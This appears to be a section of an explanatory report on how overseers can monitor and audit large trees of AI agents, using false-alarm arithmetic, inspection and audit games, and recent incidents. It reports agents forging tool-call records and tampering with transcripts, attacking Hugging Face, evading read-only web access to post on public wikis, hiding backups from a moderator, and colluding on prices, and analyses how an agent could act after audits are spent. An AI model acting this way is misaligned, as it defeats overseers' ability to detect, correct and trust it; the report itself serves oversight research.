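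A gap in monitoring can also come from a setting that nobody checks. Anthropic has filters meant to stop people using its models to develop biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging on platforms where contractors rated the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. These were conversations with contractors rather than the work of agents, but the same mistake could hide an agent tree from its monitors. A bigger budget would not have helped, because the system kept no record of what it had flagged. Anyone looking for misuse later would have had to search the raw transcripts.

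### From 100 false alarms to 1,000

Even a monitor that covers every action is useful only if someone can follow up its alarms. Suppose the company's monitor flags 1% of harmless actions. At 10,000 actions a day, that makes about 100 false alarms, and an overseer with 200 audits a day can check them all and have about 100 audits left. At 100,000 actions, there are about 1,000 false alarms, five times the number of audits. To check every alarm, the overseer would need the false-alarm rate to fall to 0.2% (200/100,000), or lower still to keep some audits for random checks.

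The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score that triggers an alarm, but the monitor then misses more harmful actions. How many more depends on how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and those of harmful actions follow another of the same width but with a higher average. If the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches about 61% at 0.2%. If the company then grows to a million actions a day, the rate has to fall to 0.02%, and the monitor catches only about 35%.

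The audit also has to recognise the harm. With a recognition rate of 0.5, the chance of discovering a particular harmful action is 40% at 10,000 actions a day, 31% at 100,000 and 18% at a million. With 200 random audits and no monitor, the chance would fall much faster, from 1% at 10,000 actions to 0.01% at a million.

Leaving the threshold unchanged and auditing a random 200 of the 1,000 alarms would be a poor choice. The monitor would still flag 80% of harmful actions, but only a fifth of the alarms would be audited, so the chance of discovery at 100,000 actions would be 8% instead of 31%.

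The reviewers could also try to review all 1,000 alarms by working faster. In an eight-hour day, ten reviewers with 20 cases each have 24 minutes per case. With 100 cases each, they have less than five minutes. Working faster would be better than raising the threshold only if they recognised more than about 38% of harmful actions at that speed.

That may be optimistic. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. They argue that multi-agent systems make this worse, because what a person thinks of as one operation can produce five requests when five agents work on it. They compiled their list of threats by asking a generative AI model to look for weaknesses in descriptions of multi-agent systems, and an expert reviewed the results. The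 threats are plausible, but the paper does not measure how quickly reviewers tire.

A second monitor is a better way to reduce false alarms. Suppose it reviews everything the first one flags, passes on 90% of the harmful actions and dismisses four-fifths of the harmless ones. The combined false-alarm rate is 0.2%, as required, and the two monitors catch 72% of harmful actions instead of 61%. This only works if the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. If both misclassify the same harmless actions, the second will confirm the false alarms instead of removing them.

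Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of filtering, and a person sees only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts its system flags. Whether the filter is good enough depends on how many of the other 1,999 are real cases, which this ratio doesn't show. The company could estimate that by planting harmful transcripts and counting how many reach the reviewers.

Real incidents may also be extremely rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. Anthropic found four incidents in the 481 million transcripts, or about one in every 120 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would have produced about 480 false alarms. Other kinds of harm may be more common. One of the four incidents happened in January and Anthropic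 did not discover it until August, so a developer can hold evidence of an incident for months without knowing it.

An overseer can also let false alarms interrupt some work. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This protects against harm when reviewers are unsure. But as agents multiply, the rule causes more unnecessary pauses, which gives teams a reason to dismiss alarms quickly.

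### The price of reconstructing the July attack

Wijk and colleagues provide the best available measurement of what it costs to reconstruct an incident involving many agents. They used about $400,000 of computing in six days to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, or a little over $300 per transcript, excluding people's time. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, and analysing 20,000 of them at the same rate would have cost about $6 million.

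The amount of monitoring work depends on how many questions investigators ask as well as how many agents they study. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deleting messages or deceiving people. Finding links between agents required another kind of search. Just to check completeness on 100 random messages, they had to search every transcript for the source of each one. Tracing all of the board's messages this way, about 63,000 excluding files, would have taken 630 times as many searches and still would not have shown who read them.

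Recording the time of each action as it happens takes almost no resources, and would have made some of this work unnecessary. The transcripts did not include these times, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them within the limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example by asking its computer for the date. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large can reverse the order of a message and its apparent effect.

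More computing power did not give the investigators enough time to read the results. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. They still lacked the time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches, including those on large joint projects and on how agents organised their teams. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 typical novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them.

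Delegating the reading to AI made the results less reliable. The first search for deception missed the false tool-call records some agents had created. After finding examples in follow-up work, the investigators searched specifically for tampering. This search led them to the 96 transcripts with clear evidence but missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board. The results also depended on how the investigators defined the behaviour. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser definitions that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer gave about 50%.

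GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often accepted other agents' accounts of their behaviour too readily. According to Albergotti, Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so much on AI. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The $400,000 therefore paid for a fast account that people could only partly check. An equally reliable account of a larger incident would need more human readers as well as more computing.

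### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught the attack?

Catching an attack early takes much less work than reconstructing it afterward, and OpenAI claims that its current safeguards would have caught the agents' attack on Hugging Face early. These safeguards include chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems read a model's reasoning as it works. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding product also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

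A monitor could probably have caught this attack. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing and continued for days, so the monitor would have needed to recognise only one of many suspicious actions. If there were 100 such actions and it had an independent 5% chance of recognising each, it would catch at least one 99.4% of the time. Large groups are easier to detect in this respect, although one blind spot could hide all 100 actions.

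But these are tests in hindsight. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done and how they had reasoned about it. A system built with that knowledge should do well on the same incident, but the tests don't show how well it would do on an attack its designers have not seen. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with these claims. A monitor that pages the security team a day before an attack is much less useful if it also sends them a hundred false alarms that day. Wijk and colleagues did not test the safeguards, so their investigation provides no evidence on either point.

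A further claim is that the filters that screen hacking requests in OpenAI's products would have flagged the high-risk output from ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because ExploitGym asks agents to write exploits, so a filter for dangerous hacking should flag both an agent doing its assigned work and one attacking Hugging Face.

An alarm also has to lead to action. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Under a new OpenAI rule, teams should pause activity when in doubt, and the company is building tools to stop runs automatically if nobody answers a page. For the July attack, the change in response may matter more than the change in detection.

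OpenAI's monitoring would be easier to judge if the company planted new kinds of attack in ordinary work without telling the people who tune the monitors. It could then publish how many attacks the monitors caught, how quickly they caught them, and how many false alarms they raised over the same period.

### Patterns that no single team's monitor can see

A company with many agents may try to keep monitoring manageable by giving each team its own monitor. Every action is then monitored, but no single monitor covers the whole job. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical workflow in which one agent's activity triggers another's. The screen for the first agent shows three tools and the screen for the second shows four, but no screen shows the full chain, which uses eleven. In another of their scenarios, a person approves one agent's stated intention without seeing that a second agent will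 make payments, a third will change financial records and a fourth will send notifications.

Separate monitors can also miss a small change that affects every team. Suppose the illustrative company counts how often its agents try to reach blocked websites. Each of its ten teams normally makes an average of two attempts a day, at random, and each team's monitor raises an alarm if it counts eight or more in a day. At least one of the ten monitors then raises a false alarm on about 1% of days. If a fault in the shared policy doubles the average to four in every team, the chance that any monitor raises an alarm on a given day is still only about 41%.

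A single monitor that adds up the attempts from all ten teams does much better. The total normally averages 20 a day, and an alarm threshold of 32 causes false alarms on slightly less than 1% of days. If every team's average doubles, the expected total is 40, and this monitor raises an alarm on about 91% of days. It reads the same logs as the ten separate monitors and needs hardly any more computing.

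A company-wide total is worse at detecting trouble confined to one team. If one team's average rises from two attempts to ten while the others stay normal, that team's own monitor raises an alarm about 78% of the time, but the company-wide monitor only about 25%. The overseer needs both monitors, and has to set each threshold a little higher to limit their combined false alarms.

A company can count events across all its teams only if every team records the same events in the same way. OpenAI is now establishing a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments, and plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a reason to escalate. Even with a common baseline, somebody has to choose which events to count. Before July, few overseers would have thought to count the folder names in a package repository, where the agents wrote their messages.

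## Which agents and decisions should be audited?

The illustrative company has only 200 audits a day, so it has to choose which actions to audit. Random sampling gives every action the same chance of being audited, regardless of its importance. Auditing important decisions more often seems better, but an untrusted agent that can predict which actions will be audited can do its harm through other actions.

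### Inspectors with too few visits

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as inspection games. An inspector with a limited number of visits faces someone who may want to break a rule. That person knows how the inspector chooses, but not what the next choice will be. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. The survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) covers later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

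A predictable audit rule fails because it shows when misconduct is safe. If a customs inspector always comes on Monday, the smuggler works on Tuesday. Random visits can also fail if the smuggler can see them. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a version in *On the Inspection Game* where the smuggler learns of each visit as it happens and can act safely after the last one.

The solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) can be used to calculate how much it matters whether a violator can see inspections. Suppose the inspector has one visit in ten days, and the violator gains 1 from a successful violation but loses 9 if caught. If the violator can't see the visit and the inspector picks the day at random, a violation on any day gains an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the violator can see the visit, the inspector has to hold it back as a threat, and should use it on the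 first day with a probability of only 1/19. Even then, the violator can gain an average of 9/19, or about 0.47, by waiting for the visit and acting afterwards.

An AI agent that knows the day's audit budget has been used up can act without risk of being audited until midnight. An overseer can often avoid this problem by reading transcripts without the agents noticing. But if the overseer stops a run, other agents may realise that an audit has taken place.

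Dresher also notes that someone might tamper with the population the inspector samples from. For an agent tree, this is a reason to sample from a complete list of actions that the agents cannot edit, because an orchestrator that decides which transcripts to hand over can defeat any sampling rule.

### Announcing the odds

The overseer can tell every agent that it audits orchestrators on a random 90% of days, as long as nobody can find out which days those are.

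Announcing the odds can even help. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example in which a leader chooses up or down and a follower chooses left or right. Up always gives the leader 1 point more than down, so the follower expects up and chooses left, and each gets 1 point. If the leader can commit to down, the follower prefers right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing up 49% of the time and down 51%, the follower still prefers right and the leader averages 2.49. A leader who drew the action first and revealed the result could get no more than 2.

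Commitment makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. Inspections usually aren't zero-sum, since both sides may prefer no violation to one that the inspector catches. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter in a book on inspection strategies, points out that false alarms also hurt both sides.

In the ten-day example, suppose the inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds and 0.5 if the inspector catches it. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector's expected loss is about 0.95 without a commitment to the inspection odds and 0.47 with one. The inspector uses the same odds in both cases. The loss is lower with a commitment because the violator then obeys the rule until the visit is over, instead of sometimes breaking it earlier.

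The overseer's commitment to audit has to be credible. An overseer whose audits never find anything will be tempted to skip them, and an agent that expects this has less reason to behave. To make the commitment credible, von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. AI agents have nothing so simple to check, and they may not believe what the overseer says about audits.

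Security forces have used this kind of model for years. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes one system that places checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and another that assigns air marshals to flights. Both assume that attackers watch the defender before choosing a target, and so know how likely each target is to be guarded.

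### One audit for eleven agents

*Audit Games* (2013) applies the same approach to an organisation that can audit only one of n targets. Suppose the company's overseer can audit either the orchestrator or one of the ten team leads, and sets the probability of auditing each. A harmful decision does 10 units of harm at the orchestrator, because its effects reach the whole tree, and 1 unit at a team lead. The adversary knows these probabilities and makes one attempt, which an audit prevents if it recognises the harm.

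Let x be the chance of auditing the orchestrator and y the chance of auditing any particular lead, so that x + 10y = 1. If audits always recognise harm, the adversary can expect to cause a loss of 10(1 − x) at the orchestrator or 1 − y at a lead. If one of these is larger, the adversary will choose it, and the overseer should move some audit probability there. The best allocation makes them equal:

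10(1 − x) = 1 − y.

Since y = (1 − x)/10, we get 1 − x = 1/10.1. The overseer should audit the orchestrator with about 90% probability and each lead with about 1% probability, which gives an expected loss of 0.99. The table compares this with some simpler rules.

| Rule | Chance of auditing the orchestrator | Chance for each lead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven equally | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.09 |
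| In proportion to the possible loss | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| Always the orchestrator | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Equalised | 90.1% | 0.99% | 0.99 |

Auditing in proportion to the possible loss results in five times the loss of the best rule. Always auditing the orchestrator is almost as good as the best rule, even though it is completely predictable, because one audit spread over ten leads hardly protects any of them. Unpredictability matters much more when the targets have similar values.

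The result changes if the overseer recognises only half of the harmful decisions it audits at the orchestrator. The adversary can then cause an expected loss of 10(1 − 0.5x) there, which is 5 even if the overseer always audits the orchestrator. Because the adversary can cause a loss of at most 1 through a lead, the overseer should still devote all its auditing to the orchestrator, leaving an expected loss of 5. It should audit the leads only if it recognises more than 90% of the harmful decisions it audits at the orchestrator.

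At a rate of 50%, extra audits of the leads would achieve nothing. A second audit of the orchestrator would cut the loss to 2.5 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but would leave it at 5 if both reviewers had the same blind spot. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) gives an example of restricted auditing, in which managers audit only the people who report to them. In an agent tree, such audits would cover every level except the orchestrator's, where a harmful decision does the most damage.

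An adversary that controls all eleven agents might also act through all of them at once, which could cause a loss of 20. If each audit prevents only the harm it finds, always auditing the orchestrator leaves an expected loss of 10, while the equalised rule leaves 10.89. Korzhyk and colleagues likewise found that some useful properties of their solutions disappear when an attacker can hit several targets.

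### Where a harmful plan becomes visible

Auditing the orchestrator can prevent losses only if the reviewer can see what is wrong with its decisions. For example, a plan to "simplify the login process" may look harmless even though the resulting code removes a security check.

Suppose a harmful plan by the orchestrator shows up in the work of all ten leads, where a reviewer recognises it 80% of the time. If the reviewer would recognise it only 50% of the time when auditing the orchestrator, auditing one randomly chosen lead instead would cut the expected loss from 5 to 2. If the plan shows up in the work of only one lead, auditing a random lead catches it 8% of the time and the expected loss is 9.2. At these recognition rates, the overseer should audit a lead instead of the orchestrator only if the harm shows up in the work of at least seven leads. These figures also assume that the overseer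 can still prevent the harm after the leads have started work, which is harder than stopping a plan.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler that places audits in teams of language-model agents while they work. It weights each output by the number of rounds since its agent was last audited, multiplied by the number of outputs affected (the output itself and everything later that depends on it). It then chooses the audit points that most reduce the unchecked work flowing into later steps. Each audit covers everything since the previous audit points, so the reviewer reads a connected piece of work instead of a single message.

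If each agent in the illustrative company produced one output and only instructions passed between levels, the orchestrator's output would affect 111 outputs, a lead's 11 and a worker's 1. A lead that had gone 11 rounds without an audit would then have a slightly higher weight than an orchestrator audited in the last round.

On a set of coordination problems, corrupted agents reduced the average score from 0.82 to 0.44. The scheduler brought it back to 0.82 using about 54,500 tokens. PeerGuard, a system that checks agents at every round, scored 0.84 with 65,800 tokens. These results suggest that well-placed audits can replace many routine ones when the problem is bad information spreading through a team. But Wang and colleagues count any agent that produces corrupted information as "malicious", whether or not it intends harm. The scheduler also follows a fixed rule, so an adversary that could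 work out the schedule might act just after an audit or in a part of the tree with a low weight.

### Actions, transcripts, paths and trees

The overseer also has to decide how much to read at a time. In the next table, reading any action counts as one audit, and each agent is assumed to take about 90 actions a day.

| Unit of audit | Actions to read | Number with 200 audits a day | Harm that it can reveal |
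|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 1 | 200 | An act that is harmful on its face |
| Whole transcript | About 90 | 2 | Harm that develops over one agent's run |
| Path from orchestrator to worker | About 270 | 3 every 4 days | A request that changes as it passes down |
| Whole tree | 10,000 | 1 every 50 days | Harm divided between branches |

Reading whole trees takes too much work to do routinely, although it may be the only way to recognise harm that is split into many small pieces. Reading a path in full also takes a lot of work, but the overseer can follow it with much less by reading only the instructions. For one worker's action, that means reading the person's request, the orchestrator's brief to the lead, the lead's brief to the worker and the action itself.

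Suppose a reviewer can recognise a harmful action only by comparing it with the brief that led to it. If the overseer samples 2% of all records independently, the chance of reading both is 0.04%. If it uses the same 200 audits on 100 pairs, each made up of an action and its brief, the chance rises to 1%. But it then reads 100 actions instead of 200, so the chance of finding an action that is recognisably harmful without its brief falls from 2% to 1%.

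Auditing pairs of records is therefore better than scattered sampling if more than about half of the harmful actions are recognisable only in context. For paths of four records, the share has to be more than about three-quarters, and for paths of L records, more than roughly 1 − 1/L.

Paths also overlap near the top of the tree, so reviewing them takes fewer audits than this. If each agent in the company receives one brief a day, there are only 111 briefs, counting the original request. The overseer could read all of them, whereas random sampling would miss 98%, and still have 89 audits left to judge actions against their full chains of instructions. This is probably the best use of the company's 200 audits, unless agents receive new instructions many times a day or the briefs are too long to read carefully.

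### Cluster sampling

Reading several actions from the same transcript is an example of cluster sampling, in which a reviewer selects groups of related records. Correlation within a group reduces what each extra record adds, as it does for agents that share a policy. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of records in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. As in the formula for the effective number of agents, dividing the number of records by this figure gives the equivalent number of independent ones.

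Clusters can still be worthwhile because a reviewer has to understand a job before judging any part of it. Suppose understanding a job takes 20 minutes and judging each action takes another 4. Ten reviewers working eight hours each can check 200 scattered actions at 24 minutes per action, as before. If r is 0.1, they could achieve the following by checking clusters instead.

| Consecutive actions read together | Clusters a day | Actions a day | Design effect | Equivalent independent actions |
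|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 1.6 | 438 |
| 90 (a whole transcript) | About 13 | About 1,140 | 9.9 | 115 |

Short runs of about seven actions give the most information in this example, and whole transcripts give less than scattered actions. The best length depends on r, and longer runs would be better if actions in the same transcript were barely correlated.

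These numbers apply to estimating how often agents misbehave. If reviewers are instead looking for a particular harmful action, their chance of reading it depends only on the share of all actions they cover. That chance is 2% with scattered actions, 7% with runs of seven and about 11% with whole transcripts. But if one agent's actions are harmful all day, the chance of reading at least one of them is 84% with scattered actions, about 61% with runs of seven and still only 11% with whole transcripts. Overseers should therefore favour longer readings if they expect a single decisive act, and scattered audits if they expect persistent misconduct.

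### What if nobody knows the values?

An overseer rarely knows that a harmful decision would cause a loss of 10 in one place and 1 in another. In the eleven-agent example, suppose the overseer plans for a loss of 10 at the orchestrator. If the true loss is 20, the expected loss is 1.98, about twice what it could be. If the true loss is only 5, the expected loss is 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the best rule. An overseer who is unsure is therefore safer overestimating the harm from decisions near the top.

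The adversary may also value targets differently from the overseer. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets that are equally valuable to the attacker but not to the defender. The defender minimises the attacker's gain by covering each target a third of the time, but minimises its own worst loss by covering them about 55%, 27% and 18% of the time. In July, an overseer who ranked targets by the damage an attack could do might have put the test's scorer near the bottom, although most of the agents wanted to learn about it.

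Learning from experience can help in some cases. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may lie to obtain benefits or loans. Their method audits false claims often enough to hold the gain from lying down to a chosen level u, which for a given claim requires an audit probability of

(payment − u)/penalty.

If the penalty for a false claim is 1,000, the auditor has to check 40% of claims for 500 to limit the expected gain from lying to 100. Claims that pay less than 100 need no audits. If the auditor doesn't know the mix of honest and ineligible applicants, it can try different rules over many rounds. Its average shortfall compared with the best rule then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. An overseer of AI agents could use a similar method for frequent, minor violations, but not for rare disasters,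 because it can't wait for several of them to learn how much harm they do.

### Agents that do not plan around audits

Many harmful actions will be mistakes, or the work of agents that know nothing about the audit policy. In these cases, the overseer doesn't need to randomise and should audit wherever the product of the probability of harm, its severity and the recognition rate is largest. If all eleven agents are equally likely to make a harmful mistake, the overseer should always audit the orchestrator. If a lead is more than ten times as likely as the orchestrator to make one, and recognition is equally good for both, the overseer should audit that lead instead.

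Planning for a strategic adversary gives up little protection in this example. Against equally likely mistakes, the equalised rule prevents 91% as much harm as always auditing the orchestrator. Korzhyk and colleagues also show that, in many security games, the best odds to announce remain a sound choice when the attacker can't observe them, so the defender often doesn't need to know how well informed the attacker is. The main condition is that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it.

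An overseer can also plan for adversaries that seldom act. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), a study of database audits, assumes that each potential attacker is unlikely to attack. In its method, the auditor works through the types of alert in order, with a cap on the budget for each type. If the first type has a cap of 80 audits and produces 150 alerts, an overseer with 200 audits still has 120 left for the other types. Without the cap, harmless alerts of the first type could use up most of the budget.

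Agents may also respond to audits they only imagine. In July, many agents worked hard to get around a transcript check that OpenAI did not run. An overseer therefore needs to know what agents believe about audits, as well as whether they reason strategically.

### Audits that deter and audits that teach

The eleven-agent example counts only the harm that an audit stops. The prospect of an audit can also deter an agent from attempting harm, so an audit that finds nothing to act on may still have been worthwhile. Das and colleagues find that, in their model, higher penalties and audits that take fewer resources can only help the auditor. *Audit Games* adds that punishment creates a threatening environment, which burdens the organisation even when nobody breaks a rule.

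Deterrence may be weak for AI agents. Stopping a run penalizes an agent only if it could still gain something by continuing, and several of the agents that took the greatest risks in July were almost out of budget. By the formula above, a smaller penalty requires more frequent audits. An overseer could therefore check agents more often near the end of their runs, or when they have concluded that their task is impossible.

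Training a policy on audit results can also teach it what reviewers notice. Suppose agents commit 100 harmful acts, half of a kind that audits detect 90% of the time and half of a kind they detect 10% of the time. If the overseer audited all of them, it would catch 50 and miss 50. If training on these results then eliminated 90% of the easily detected acts but only 10% of the others, 50 acts would remain, of which audits would catch 9 and miss 41. The number caught would fall by 82%, but the number missed would fall by only 18%.

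An overseer who saw only the caught cases would greatly overestimate the improvement. To measure the actual improvement, the overseer could keep a random share of the audits out of training and have reviewers examine those cases with methods the developer has never used to train the policy.

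## What changes when agents share files, memory and messages?

Auditing an agent's action together with its brief works if the brief caused the action. But an agent that can also read shared files may act on something its orchestrator never wrote, and a reviewer who follows only the chain of instructions will miss that cause.

### A tax error with three authors

Suppose several agents are rebuilding a shop's website and share a notes file. The first agent imports the product catalogue. It opens a sample file of trade prices, correctly sees that they exclude tax, writes "prices exclude tax" in the notes and finishes its run. A second agent, working on invoices, reads the note and writes a program that adds 20% tax to any price. It then adds "use the invoice program for all totals" to the notes. The next day, a third agent follows that instruction when it builds the checkout page. The shop's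 retail prices already include tax, so a £120 coat comes to £144 in a test order. An engineer notices the error before any customer pays.

The second agent took the first agent's remark about one file as a general fact, and the third agent took the second's advice as an instruction. The third agent's transcript contains the instruction but no reason for it. The second agent's transcript contains the mistaken belief about tax but not the sample file that explains it. The first agent's transcript contains the sample file but ends a day before the checkout page existed. The engineer needs all three transcripts and the editing history of the notes file to explain the £144.

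In the baseline model, tasks are separate, so stopping the agent that caused a problem also ends the problem. Here the agent that wrote the first note had already stopped. If the engineer replaces the third agent with a fresh copy, the copy will read the same notes and probably make the same mistake. The engineer has to correct the notes, the invoice program and anything else that agents built on them.

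### How agents in training began to leave notes

The tax error came from a file that the agents were supposed to share. Months before the message board of July 2026, agents in some of OpenAI's training runs started sharing information through systems that nobody had intended for that.

After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training, looking for communication outside the collaboration tool it trains them to use. It found that agents often began by writing notes in shared infrastructure for their own later use or to test whether a system worked. Other agents came across the notes, sometimes inferred that they were not alone, and tried to use the same place to collaborate. In a hypothetical example that OpenAI considers typical, an agent posts its answer to question 12 of a test and asks for the answer to question 19.

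OpenAI believes models learned from the approved tool that working with other agents helps, and generalised this to settings where the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the habit.

OpenAI also measured how the behaviour changed during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. An overseer who only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change. For example, if serious cases rose from 10 to 100 in every 100,000 runs while all cases stayed at 1,000, the total would not show the rise.

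### Limits of a search in hindsight

OpenAI's review of millions of training and evaluation records is good evidence that agents were improvising communication channels before July, but much weaker evidence of why they did so. To test whether the collaboration tool caused the habit, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the tool and compare the two, and it reports no such experiment. Agents might instead have learned to leave notes because notes helped them finish tasks.

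The trend comes from a single training run, so it may not hold for others. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so a steep line could still represent few cases. It also tuned its search with hindsight, and the search is probably best at finding behaviour that resembles the July attack as a result.

Reviewing an agent's written reasoning can miss communication that the agent doesn't mention there. If agents write less about their messages as training goes on, the measured rate can stay flat while the real rate rises. This problem may grow with newer models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the reasoning of its later model Astra reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's reasoning did.

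### About 18,000 posts on public wikis

People outside OpenAI found a separate case without access to the company's records. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public wikis, websites that visitors can edit. Their report, on collusion.wiki, traces most of the posts to a German wiki for software developers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

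The agents answered timed questions that required web research. A task usually had five rounds. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, but only 65 seconds for a later question once it appeared. Many agents got questions that others had already answered. A shared list of questions and answers was therefore very valuable, because an agent that learned its next question early could research it during the break.

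The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way around this restriction. The programmer Simon Willison summarises the timeline. Agents made test edits on one wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on the German wiki on May 24. A moderator cleaned up the pages on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup under a name the moderator would reach last. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2.

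The researchers had to infer from external evidence who was running the agents. Many agents chose names that included "OpenAI", but anyone could do that. About 98.5% of the edits on the German wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies besides OpenAI use. OpenAI's own web-reading tool usually requested the same pages within minutes of an edit, which is better evidence. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI also started reading the pages on June 21, the day before the posts stopped. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode publicly but has since acknowledged it.

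If the researchers are right about the visitors, some people at OpenAI saw agents using a public wiki as a message board 17 days before the July board opened. This news, like news of the internal message board, may not have reached the leaders responsible for detecting incidents.

The researchers acknowledge that they had the agents' posts but not their reasoning, which would have revealed much more about the agents' motives and strategy. They also do not know whether the task was part of training or a test. Some deleted pages are lost because the wikis kept only edits above a certain length. The researchers counted over 3,700 names, but the number of agents may differ, since an agent could use several names or two agents could pick the same one.

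Other cases are harder to attribute. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. They could read the posts but usually could not tell which company ran the agents. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, found unexpected agent activity on government websites and could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI.

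Leaving notes does not always lead to coordination. In *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reports that agents it believes were OpenAI's wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that agents used its systems to coordinate. Coordination may simply depend on whether another agent with a related task finds the notes.

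### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Experiments can compare many groups of agents on the same task, whereas an incident shows only what agents did in one set of circumstances. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a series of such experiments from August, mostly with groups of agents running on the same Claude model.

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. With 80 agents, groups running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, largely because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on each other's files and still completed most of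 their changes. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take its assignments made little difference.

The agents that kept to their own files are the easiest for an overseer to check, because almost every file has one author. As models get better at working together, more files will have several authors, and faults will be harder to trace to a particular agent.

Copies of a model often make the same choice independently, which can also look like communication. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. An investigator reading the transcripts might conclude that one agent had suggested the name to the others.

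In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents with identical costs sell goods, and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls both cases collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because identical models with identical costs might settle on the same price without coordinating.

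Two more experiments tested how well agents judge what other agents tell them. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 was still right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. In the second, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these together favoured the right option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

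Agents that share messages can therefore spread a false claim while ignoring a true and important one. They may ignore a warning about a bad instruction if it comes from only one agent and contradicts what all the others believe, which is a problem for an overseer who hopes that honest agents will warn each other.

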